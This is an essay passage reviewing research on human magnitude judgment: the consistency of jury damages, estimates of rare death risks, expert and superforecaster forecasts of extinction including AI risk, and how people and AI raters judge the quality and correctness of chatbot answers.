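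Suppose jurors share the exponent n and agree on how severe each case is, but each juror has a different k. Each juror's awards will then rank the cases correctly, and the ratios between those awards will be the same for every juror. The dollar amounts will differ between any two jurors by the ratio of their k values.

As with the surgeons' pooled predictions, this can put cases in the wrong order even if every juror ranks them perfectly. Suppose one juror would award $1 million in a terrible case and $100,000 in a mild one, while another would award $20 million and $2 million. If the first juror hears the terrible case and the second hears the mild one, the mild case gets twice the award. The simulation used a different jury for each case, as courts do. The correlation of .42 is therefore not evidence that individuals rank cases badly when they answer in dollars.

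Other evidence fits the diagnosis. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), the technical account of the experiment, describes the results as typical of judgments on unbounded scales, which usually vary a lot, have a long tail of very high numbers, and spread out more as the average rises. Participants also emphasized the dollar amounts when commenting on what they found hardest. A modulus should reduce the variation, and in a separate experiment by Saks and colleagues on awards for pain and suffering, people's awards varied far less when they were told the average or usual range for similar injuries.

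The same problem arises when government agencies survey people about what they would pay to protect something that has no market price, such as a stretch of wilderness. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that survey respondents and jurors are both expressing an attitude in dollars. The dollar amounts correlate highly with other measures of the same attitude but vary much more.

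Some of the disagreement may have arisen because jurors who wanted to hurt a firm equally had different ideas of how rich it was. Participants gave large and medium-sized firms about the same outrage and punishment ratings, but the average award was $1,009,994 against large firms and $526,398 against medium ones. They evidently wanted the penalty to hurt, and it takes a larger sum to hurt a larger firm. The experiment can't separate disagreement about a firm's wealth from an arbitrary choice of unit.

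### Judging one thing against another

Stevens's listeners could at least compare each sound with the one before. Some psychologists, notably Donald Laming, have proposed that people make all such judgments this way, including those that look absolute.

Much of the evidence comes from a task called absolute identification. The experimenter numbers a set of stimuli that differ in only one respect, such as tones of different loudness, then presents them one at a time and asks for the number of each. People usually start making mistakes once there are more than about seven tones, even when neighbouring tones are easy to tell apart side by side.

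Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), explain this with a model in which people have no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. A person senses the difference between the present stimulus and the last one, and combines it with the correct answer to the last one, which the experimenter has just revealed. In its simplest form,

answer = last correct answer + (difference ÷ size of one step).

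If the last tone was number 4 and this one seems two steps louder, the person answers 6. They reach this seemingly absolute number by comparing the two tones and adding the difference to 4, which they can do only because feedback gave them the last tone's number. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, by the same researchers, reports that what came just before also strongly affects how people sort stimuli into categories.

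Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the model doesn't predict how long people take to answer. They also found that people are more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, which the model could reproduce only by getting other results wrong. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this improvement when fitted to individual trials, but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two experiments that count against the idea that people identify a stimulus by comparing it with the previous one.

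Even on the relative account, people need some lasting knowledge. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, point out that knowing the size of one step is enough only if the stimuli are evenly spaced. With uneven spacing, people must also remember how the categories are laid out. The two sides disagree about what people store and how they use it, but both are trying to explain why people are poor at naming absolute levels.

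In the Texas experiment, each participant judged a first case from a separate envelope before seeing the other nine. Ratings of a case seen alone were closer to the middle of the scale, and once participants had other cases to compare, they rated serious cases as more serious and mild ones as milder. Judgments made in isolation were therefore not extreme enough, like probabilities with a calibration slope above 1. Sunstein and his co-authors consider this effect a much smaller source of erratic awards than the dollar scale. But real jurors hear only one case, and an overseer who grades AI outputs one by one may also have little to compare the first ones with.

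Comparing cases can also change how people rank them. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues argue in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001) that people judge a lone case against others of the same kind that come to mind. An extreme business fraud judged alone provokes great outrage because it is much worse than most frauds. When people judge it alongside a case of physical injury, their judgments shift, sometimes enough to reverse which of the two they would punish more.

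The 2001 paper also reports that people agree less on rankings when the cases involve different kinds of harm. It quotes Justice Stephen Breyer, who said the commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines did not rationalize the whole system because people asked to rank every crime by the punishment it deserved would produce different lists. The mock juries agreed closely when ranking lawsuits that were all about injured customers. They would probably have agreed less if the list had included libel, pollution and sexual harassment.

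### Converting ratings into awards

If jurors agree about severity but have no common unit, a court could ask them only about severity and supply the unit itself. Sunstein and his co-authors propose a preset conversion function for this. A large sample of the public would first judge many cases, some people giving punishment ratings and others giving dollar amounts. Statisticians would then fit a curve linking the two. At a trial, the jury would rate the case from 0 to 6, and the court would read the award off the curve. Alternatively, the jury could place the case among a set of standard anchor cases.

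The researchers tried the first version on their own data. They fitted power functions to the 28 cases, with separate curves for large and medium-sized firms because firm size affected the awards but not the ratings. For each case, they simulated 100 dollar juries and 100 punishment juries, converted the punishment ratings into dollars, and measured how far each jury's result fell from the community's award. The converted ratings came closer in 25 of the 28 cases. In the median case, the typical error of the dollar juries was 2.18 times that of the converted ratings. In one case of severe injury by a medium-sized firm, the typical error was $913,481 for dollar juries and $402,414 for converted ratings.

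Jurors who never mentioned money predict the community's award better than jurors who did, because dollar awards are so noisy. The last column of the earlier table shows the same result without any conversion (.77 against .69). A rule of thumb from the theory of mental tests is that a measure's correlation with its own long-run average is about the square root of the correlation between two repetitions of it. For dollar juries, the correlation between repetitions is .42, and its square root is about .65, close to the .69 that the researchers found. Dollar juries answer the right question, but their answers are too noisy to predict the award much better than that. For punishment juries, the correlation is .89, and its square root is about .94. Their actual figure of .77 is well below that, partly because they answer a slightly different question, which leaves out the size of the firm. That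 difference reduces their accuracy less than noise reduces the accuracy of dollar juries.

The test somewhat favored the proposal, because the researchers fitted the curves to the same cases they used to measure the errors. New cases would give a fairer estimate. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since a simple power curve has few parameters and the dollar juries' errors were large.

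A more serious limitation is that the level of the curve comes from the public's dollar answers, each of which rests on an arbitrary unit. The median of hundreds of such answers is stable but not necessarily sensible. Experiments by Hastie, Schkade and Payne show that jurors award more when the plaintiff asks for more. If the survey had mentioned a large demand in every case, the community's awards would probably have been higher, and so would the curve. A conversion function can therefore make awards predictable while leaving all of them too high or too low.

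Sunstein and his co-authors recognize that predictability may not be enough, so they offer a second version in which experts set the curve from their knowledge of how a given sum would affect a firm. The jury would still decide how much punishment the conduct deserves, and the experts would translate that into dollars. This would be better than a public survey if the main problem is that ordinary people don't know how much a million dollars matters to a large company. It would also require the experts to agree with one another, which the experiment did not test.

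A ratio limit is a cruder way to make awards predictable. McMichael and Viscusi would cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, except when someone is killed or injured. In those cases, courts would work from the value of a statistical life, a standard economic measure of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. All the mock cases involved injury, so the exception would have covered them all. Unlike the conversion function, a ratio limit doesn't reduce the variation among awards that fall below it. Sunstein and his co-authors say nobody defends such limits except as an easy way to prevent the most outrageous awards.

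### What discussion does to the numbers

The simulated jurors never spoke to each other, but in a later study about 3,000 people recorded a private judgment and then met in groups of six to reach a unanimous verdict, either in dollars or on a punishment scale from 0 to 8. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) reports that discussion made dollar awards even more erratic.

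Deliberation also made the awards larger. Sunstein (2024) reports in *The outrage heuristic* that in 27% of cases the jury's award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had privately favoured. One jury, in which three people favoured $10 million, one favoured $2 million and two favoured $300,000 or less, awarded $15 million. In a case about a man who nearly drowned on a defective yacht, the median individual judgment was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. The 2000 paper attributes the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher sum are more persuasive in discussion than arguments for a lower one.

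Discussion affected punishment ratings differently. When the median juror started at 4 or above, the group usually ended up harsher than that median, and when the median was below 4, the group usually ended up more lenient. This widens the differences between cases but should leave most cases in the same order.

These results weaken the first experiment's assumption that the median of 12 private judgments can stand in for a jury's verdict. Real juries that set dollar awards may well agree even less than the .42 suggests. The results also complicate the proposal to convert ratings into dollars. If jurors talked before giving their rating, a curve fitted to private ratings would overstate the award in serious cases, so a court would have to fit the curve to group verdicts or collect ratings before any discussion.

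### Evidence from real trials

Awards in actual trials look more orderly. *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues, 1997) found a strong correlation between compensatory and punitive damages in a year of jury verdicts from 45 populous American counties, and again in 25 years of awards from California and Cook County, Illinois. The analysis used the logarithms of the awards, and these are fairly predictable from the facts of a case.

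Sunstein and colleagues accept this finding but answer that "defendants and plaintiffs live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars." A forecast accurate to within a factor of three looks respectable on a log scale, but a firm expecting to pay $10 million could end up paying anywhere from about $3.3 million to $30 million.

Part of the gap between .89 and .42 may come from the long tail of the dollar awards. An ordinary correlation in dollars gives great weight to a few enormous sums, while a scale from 0 to 6 leaves no room for any. Taking logarithms would shrink the tail, and the juries' dollar awards would probably look more consistent.

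The mock cases also lacked the best clue real jurors have, because compensation was $200,000 in every case and so could not help participants tell a $50,000 wrong from a $5 million one. Real jurors have usually just settled on a compensatory figure, which can act as a modulus. Sunstein and his co-authors reply that this merely swaps one kind of arbitrariness for another, because the size of the victim's loss may be a poor guide to how much punishment is right. That may be so, but in saying so they concede that real awards can be more predictable than the experimental ones.

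Studies comparing juries with judges have reached different conclusions. *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, analysed thousands of trials across 10 years and found that juries and judges award punitive damages in about the same ratio to compensation. *Punitive Damages*, an analysis in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, found that juries award punitive damages more often than judges and in larger amounts. It also identified 63 punitive awards of $100 million or more, 95% of them by juries, and found no significant correlation between these and the compensatory damages. However, selecting only cases with huge punitive awards removes most of the variation needed to detect a correlation, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary awards. Trial records also can't show how much two juries would differ on the same case, since courts rarely try a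 case twice.

*Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) criticizes the wider programme of mock-jury research that includes the Texas experiment. The mock trials were very short, favoured the plaintiff, and left out the defendant's arguments and counter-proposals on damages. Florida had about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of them were in product liability cases like those in the experiment. Vidmar also stresses that Exxon paid for much of the research and cited it in court while fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Sunstein and his co-authors disclosed the funding and said that the company had no responsibility for their conclusions.

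These are good reasons to distrust the advice to take damages away from juries. They matter less for the comparison between ratings and dollars, because all three groups read the same short, one-sided accounts. It isn't obvious why short accounts alone would make people agree about punishment but disagree about money. A fuller trial might still narrow the gap by giving jurors figures to start from.

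Since no true award exists, the experiment can show that juries' dollar awards are inconsistent but not that a given award is wrong. Economists would say that if the purpose is to deter, total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. For a harm of $200,000 and a chance of one in four, the total is $800,000, of which $600,000 is punitive. But Sunstein reports that when experimenters varied the stated chance of detection, people's awards did not change. A strong majority also disapproved of lowering penalties on the grounds that detection was likely. By the economists' standard, jurors could agree on the exact amount and still be wrong. They seem to be trying to decide what the wrongdoer deserves, and there is no accepted formula for that.

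## Estimates of very small risks, from causes of death to human extinction

Researchers can check people's estimates of how many die each year of botulism, asthma or stroke against official statistics, which they can't do with judgments of what a company deserves to pay. In an early study, Selvidge asked five people to rank accidents and crimes by frequency and then to estimate how often each happened. Their rankings were fairly accurate, but their estimates were poor. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) investigated the same question on a much larger scale in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*.

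### Forty-one causes of death

The researchers listed 41 causes of death, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to all diseases together, which killed about 1.7 million people a year. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters saw 106 pairs of causes. For each pair, they said which cause killed more Americans and how many times more.

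On average, the students chose correctly 71% of the time and the league members 77%. These figures aren't comparable with doctors' C-statistics, because the researchers picked the pairs to cover a wide range of ratios. People generally got the order right when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other. They often got closer pairs wrong, sometimes badly. For example, stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of students thought it killed more.

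Their estimates of the ratios were much worse. The typical student was wrong by a factor of 22.5 and the typical league member by a factor of 17.6. They also understated the biggest differences. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average estimate was 106 times.

In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. The researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The averages below are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very large answers.

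| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, group told 50,000 | Estimate, group told 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Diseases killed about 1.7 million times as many people as vitamin poisoning, but in the first group's average estimates the ratio was only about 340. Even so, the logarithms of the average estimates correlated at about .9 with the logarithms of the true figures. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against reading much into this correlation. When the true figures span more than a million to one, anyone who knows that botulism kills fewer people than cancer will get a high correlation.

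The students weren't simply avoiding large numbers. Similar students used ratios in the thousands, and did not compress the differences, when they compared how often pairs of English words appear in print. The students' answers about causes of death were also consistent. On average, they said that accidents killed 26.3 times as many people as stroke, and that stroke killed 10.5 times as many as emphysema. Those ratios imply that accidents killed 276 times as many people as emphysema, and when the students compared the two directly, they said 269. They seem to have had a stable scale in mind, but it didn't match the actual death rates.

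### Biased memory or noise

Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed many of the errors to the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Murders and tornadoes are more memorable than deaths from diabetes. The local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common. The same heuristic might explain the compression. If people can recall about as many examples of a rare cause as of a common one, their estimates for the two will be too similar. Anchoring may also explain it, if people start from a number they have in mind and don't move far enough from it. The group that was told about the 50,000 road deaths gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

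The researchers told one group of students how publicity and vividness distort such judgments and asked them to allow for it, but these students did no better than those who had received no warning.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, argue that much of the compression needs no psychological bias at all. It could be regression toward the mean, which occurs whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated. If one plots the logarithm of the estimates against the logarithm of the true figures, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is

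slope = correlation × (spread of estimates ÷ spread of true figures).

If estimates and actual frequencies have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9, plotting estimates against actual frequencies gives a slope of 0.9, so rare causes look overestimated and common ones underestimated. Swapping the axes gives the same slope but the opposite bias, because the causes that people think are rare turn out to be more common than they think. Hertwig and his co-authors found this reversal in individual estimates from 45 German students. It was not perfectly symmetrical, so noise may not explain everything.

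Noise explains the American averages less well. If noise caused the bias, sorting the causes of death by their estimates instead of their true figures should reverse it, but it doesn't. In the group told about road deaths, leaving out road deaths, the ten causes with the lowest average estimates were all overestimated and the ten with the highest were all underestimated. Averaging removes most of the random scatter between individuals, so the students must have shared a tendency to compress the scale. That tendency could still be sensible, because someone who knows little about a disease minimizes the expected error by guessing near the middle of the range. There is also more room to overestimate a cause that kills two people a year than to underestimate it.

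Neither account explains every error in ranking. Hertwig and his co-authors compared two models of how people judge which of two risks is more common. One assumes that people know the true frequencies, but that their estimates regress toward the average. The other assumes that they count the cases they recall among family, friends and acquaintances. The two models predicted people's choices about equally well. But in 199 of 736 comparisons, most people picked the rarer risk, which the first model can never predict. The second predicted 162 of these errors, but also 74 that didn't occur.

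The claim that news coverage distorts people's estimates has less support. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the American data together with a German and a Swiss replication. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's judgments showed the same distortion only in the original American data. The combined evidence was about 7 to 1 against such a distortion in judgments. The number of cases people knew of in their own social circles predicted their judgments much better. Pachur worked on both replications, but most of the other datasets also showed no special overestimation of dramatic deaths, though they had no measures of media coverage. The analysis used ranks, so it tests how people order the causes of death more than how large their estimates are.

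The German study also shows that the two kinds of accuracy are only weakly related. Students estimated yearly deaths for the original list of causes and yearly new cases for two lists of diseases.

| List | Range of true figures | Rank correlation of median estimates with the truth | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of death | 0 to 783,645 | .93 | 3.0 |
| Cancers | 551 to 46,248 | .55 | 1.7 |
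| Infectious diseases | 0.25 to 203,864 | .63 | 5.9 |

The students' estimates were closest to the truth for cancers, which they ranked least accurately. Cancers differ less in frequency, so they are harder to rank, but a guess of a few thousand can't be very far off for most of them. A good ranking may therefore depend as much on how widely the risks differ as on the judge's skill.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

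People estimating the chance of human extinction have no statistics to consult and can't recall cases among their friends. Unlike weather forecasters, they also can't learn from their mistakes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback in this field is slow and that good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, nevertheless asked for numbers. It brought together experts on the various hazards and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. Few changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion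 beneath it, the median forecasts for 2100 included these:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

Both groups rated the risk from AI well above the risk from nuclear war. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the institute says, but only in percentage points. The ratio between their estimates is nearly the same for both hazards. A single multiplier, like the one that separates two jurors who agree on severity, would explain this pattern.

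Engineered pathogens don't fit this explanation. Superforecasters gave them a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. If the two groups were closest on nuclear war, where they differed by about half a percentage point, the experts must have put the risk from pathogens at about 0.5% or more, at least some 50 times the superforecasters' figure. The groups may well disagree about order too, since superforecasters thought nuclear war over seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies such risks, ranked the two the other way round in *The Precipice*, estimating the risk over the next century at about 1 in 30 for engineered pathogens and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes short of extinction, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain why the order is reversed.

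The experts' ranking also combines judgments from different groups, because the figure for each hazard comes from specialists in that hazard. If AI specialists use larger numbers than nuclear specialists for the same level of risk, the combined order could be wrong, as with the surgeons' pooled predictions.

The experts also may not represent their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters. Self-selection was more extreme in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate was 70%, although the question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction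 and assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded.

### High on one hazard, high on the rest

Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Part of the reason may be that, like jurors naming dollar amounts, they have no shared way to turn a judgment into a number. "Very unlikely" might mean 1% to one person and one in a million to another.

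But they might really disagree. Someone who thinks civilization is fragile and governments cope badly with emergencies has reason to worry about every hazard on the list. The hazards may also be linked, since an AI arms race could make nuclear war more likely.

The tournament offers some evidence of real disagreement. The participants most and least worried about AI differed mainly over whether to reason from how the technology works (an inside view) or from how often predictions of doom have come true (an outside view), which is a dispute about evidence. The two groups also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so those who gave high extinction figures can't have been inflating all their numbers. They might still interpret very small percentages differently from the other group, which ordinary forecasts would not reveal.

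Asking the same people about rare events with known frequencies would help separate the two explanations. If the participants who gave high extinction figures also overestimated deaths from lightning or botulism, the more likely cause would be how they use the scale. If they estimated those deaths accurately, it would be harder to attribute their extinction figures to their use of the scale.

### Odds instead of percentages

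The best evidence that the scale itself matters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, a sample of 912 college graduates. Asked for percentages, they gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers gave examples of low-probability events and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median chance of extinction fell to about 1 in 15 million.

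The first figure is about 750,000 times the second. With percentages, the public seemed more worried than superforecasters and almost as worried as experts, but with odds it seemed far less worried than either group. The difference was much smaller in 1978, when the students who heard the larger death toll gave estimates two to six times as high for the eight rarest causes. Those students at least knew roughly what people die of, whereas members of the public have almost nothing to help them judge whether the chance of extinction is nearer to one in twenty or one in a million.

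The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the odds and how much from the examples. Some readers of the institute's announcement suspected the odds, because people see percentages in election forecasts, where the chances are usually between 5% and 95%, but see odds in lotteries. Others suspected the examples, because people who have just read several tiny probabilities may take them as a hint that a similar answer is expected. One reader proposed separating the two effects by showing some people rare events, such as a newborn's chance of becoming US president, written as percentages, and showing others common events, such as a coin landing tails, written as odds.

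The institute had tried the odds question only on the public. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and on superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that the estimates would still look completely different if the superforecasters' figure fell by three orders of magnitude instead of six. That fall would turn 1% into 1 in 100,000. The employee added that there was very little research on forecasting low probabilities and that the institute had begun a project on it.

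It isn't obvious which format better reflects what people believe. Asking for percentages encourages whole-number answers, and the smallest one above zero, 1%, is already a large risk of extinction. Some forecasters answer zero instead. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 5 of 157 tournament participants put the chance of extinction at exactly 0, as did 10 of 161 for extinction by nuclear war. A forecaster who answers zero is claiming certainty, which seems much too strong for events this hard to predict.

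There are also reasons to doubt very small figures such as 1 in 15 million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when scientists calculate the chance of a disaster, they really give the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be even higher. One statistical model that Ord and his co-authors cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the best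 journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The graduates who answered 1 in 15 million were presumably guessing, but the same reasoning applies to them. Anyone who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasons for dismissing extinction are wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if they are, should estimate the risk as at least one in a million. This is a reason to distrust the very low figure, but it doesn't support the 5%. Doubts about an argument can multiply a tiny probability many times over, but they barely change one that is already 5% or 10%.

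### Forecasts that have come due

The tournament also asked about nearer events, and 38 of those questions had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI.

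Superforecasters were further off on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test competition mathematics, knowledge of many academic subjects and comprehension of long texts. The superforecasters, who gave the lower chance of extinction from AI, had therefore also underestimated how fast AI would improve.

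This is some reason, though not a strong one, to move toward the experts' figure, particularly for anyone who thinks faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. A forecaster can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right that even very capable AI is unlikely to kill everyone. The errors on test scores are also far too small to explain a gap of almost eightfold alone, and the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed about the near future. Short-run questions can show who understands the technology better, but not how to interpret a forecaster's 0.38% or 3%, because so few events with probabilities that low ever happen.

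## People judging whether AI answers are good, correct or harmful

AI answers offer a good test of whether people rank better than they estimate, because anyone with an answer key can check whether a chatbot got a physics question right, while nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction by 2100. Few studies have run this test directly, and their results favour ranking less strongly than the results from doctors and mock juries do.

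### Guessing when a chatbot is right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States for their two main experiments. For each of 40 questions, participants read a language model's answer and explanation, then gave the probability that the answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the test of academic knowledge also used in the forecasting tournament, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions that GPT-4o mini had answered in a few words. All three models are much weaker than current ones.

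The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its proposed answer was true. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and averaged the gap between confidence and actual accuracy in each band, which would be 0 for a perfectly calibrated judge.

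| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, people, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

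With ordinary explanations, people did worse than the model on both measures. On the multiple-choice questions, their confidence differed from the true accuracy by 26 to 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they trusted the answers too much. They also ranked the answers poorly, with AUCs of about 0.6.

The trivia results are evidence against the idea that ranking is the easier skill. People's calibration was nearly as good as the model's, but their AUC was far lower. This doesn't mean they had a good sense of the probabilities, since giving every answer a 63% chance of being correct, which was the model's overall accuracy, would have produced almost no calibration error.

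Steyvers and his co-authors calculated the AUC separately for each participant and then averaged the results, so differences in how people use the probability scale can't explain the poor ranking. Such differences might explain it for the surgeons whose predictions researchers pooled. People who thought they knew a subject did not do clearly better at judging answers about it.

The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which meant including many hard ones. This cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% to 55% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 63%, so a participant who knew how reliable these models usually were would have overestimated their accuracy on these questions. But PaLM 2's accuracy only fell from 51% to 50%, and people were worst calibrated about PaLM 2.

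### Long explanations and honest wording

In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write explanations worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer, and varied their length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. These figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" was often misleading.

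The researchers tested the effect of honest wording by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" at 65% confidence or less, "sure" above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. Calibration and ranking both improved for all three models, as the table shows.

The researchers had chosen those cut-offs to give good results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried (an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203) was still better than the results with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations to sound either more or less sure, produced similar gains.

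The phrases gave people a rough version of the model's own confidence, which ranked the answers better than people could on their own, so the improvement doesn't show that they became better judges of the answers. When participants then answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, matched wording did not make them more accurate. Those who departed from the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could now tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to choose a better one.

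These were still absolute judgments, since participants saw one answer at a time. They might have done better with two answers side by side.

### Human and AI raters of phone conversations

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had people and two AI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, score 242 conversations with automated voice agents, about half concerning retail orders and half telecoms faults. The scores covered measures such as how many turns the agent wasted and whether it asked for confirmation before doing something irreversible. The researchers conclude that human and AI raters often ranked the measures alike but gave different scores, and interpret this as a difference in calibration.

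The human and AI raters ranked the measures similarly. Both found, for instance, that retail agents were efficient but recovered from few of their errors. This is useful to someone deciding what to fix, but it doesn't show that a human and an AI would agree on which of two calls went worse.

Even for measures, the study's main figures overstate how closely human and AI scores agree. In retail, the correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. But one of the ten measures, a count of turns, has much higher values than the others, which inflates both figures. Without it, the correlations in the study's data fall to about 0.70 and 0.76. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, were 0.62 and 0.54.

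In telecoms they were 0.24 and 0.50, so the order itself differed. Asking before irreversible actions ranked third of the ten measures in the human scores, at 0.99, but eighth in both AI models' scores, at about 0.2. Singh and his co-authors suggest that the scoring instructions were ambiguous. Handing a caller over to a human may be safe, but a literal reader could count it as failing to finish the job, and rescaling the scores would not resolve that disagreement about what counts as safe.

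To support their interpretation, Singh and colleagues cite *Evaluating Large Language Models as Raters in Large-Scale Writing Assessments* (2025), which compared human, GPT and Claude raters of essays. It found that scores were more reliable for relative decisions, such as putting one essay above another, than for absolute ones, such as whether an essay meets a fixed standard. But "relative decision" is a technical term for using scores only to order the essays, which doesn't require raters to compare two essays side by side. The finding is therefore not direct evidence that people compare better than they grade.

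The direction of the result also follows from how statisticians define the two kinds of reliability. In the usual definitions,

relative reliability = E / (E + N),

absolute reliability = E / (E + N + S),

where E is how much the essays truly differ, N is the noise that can change their order, and S is how much raters differ in severity. Since S can't be negative, the absolute figure can never be the higher one. If E is 4 and N and S are both 1, the relative reliability is 0.80 and the absolute reliability 0.67. The informative part of such a study is therefore the size of the gap, which shows how much of the disagreement comes from some raters being harsher than others.

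### Rating and comparing the same outputs

A better test has people both rate and compare the same outputs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes such a dataset, built to train reward models. Three to five annotators saw each request with two AI responses. They rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not call the two equal.

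Annotators' preferences mostly matched their ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Comparison did add detail, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating. A five-point scale is bound to produce many ties, though, so a scale with more steps might also have separated some of these pairs.

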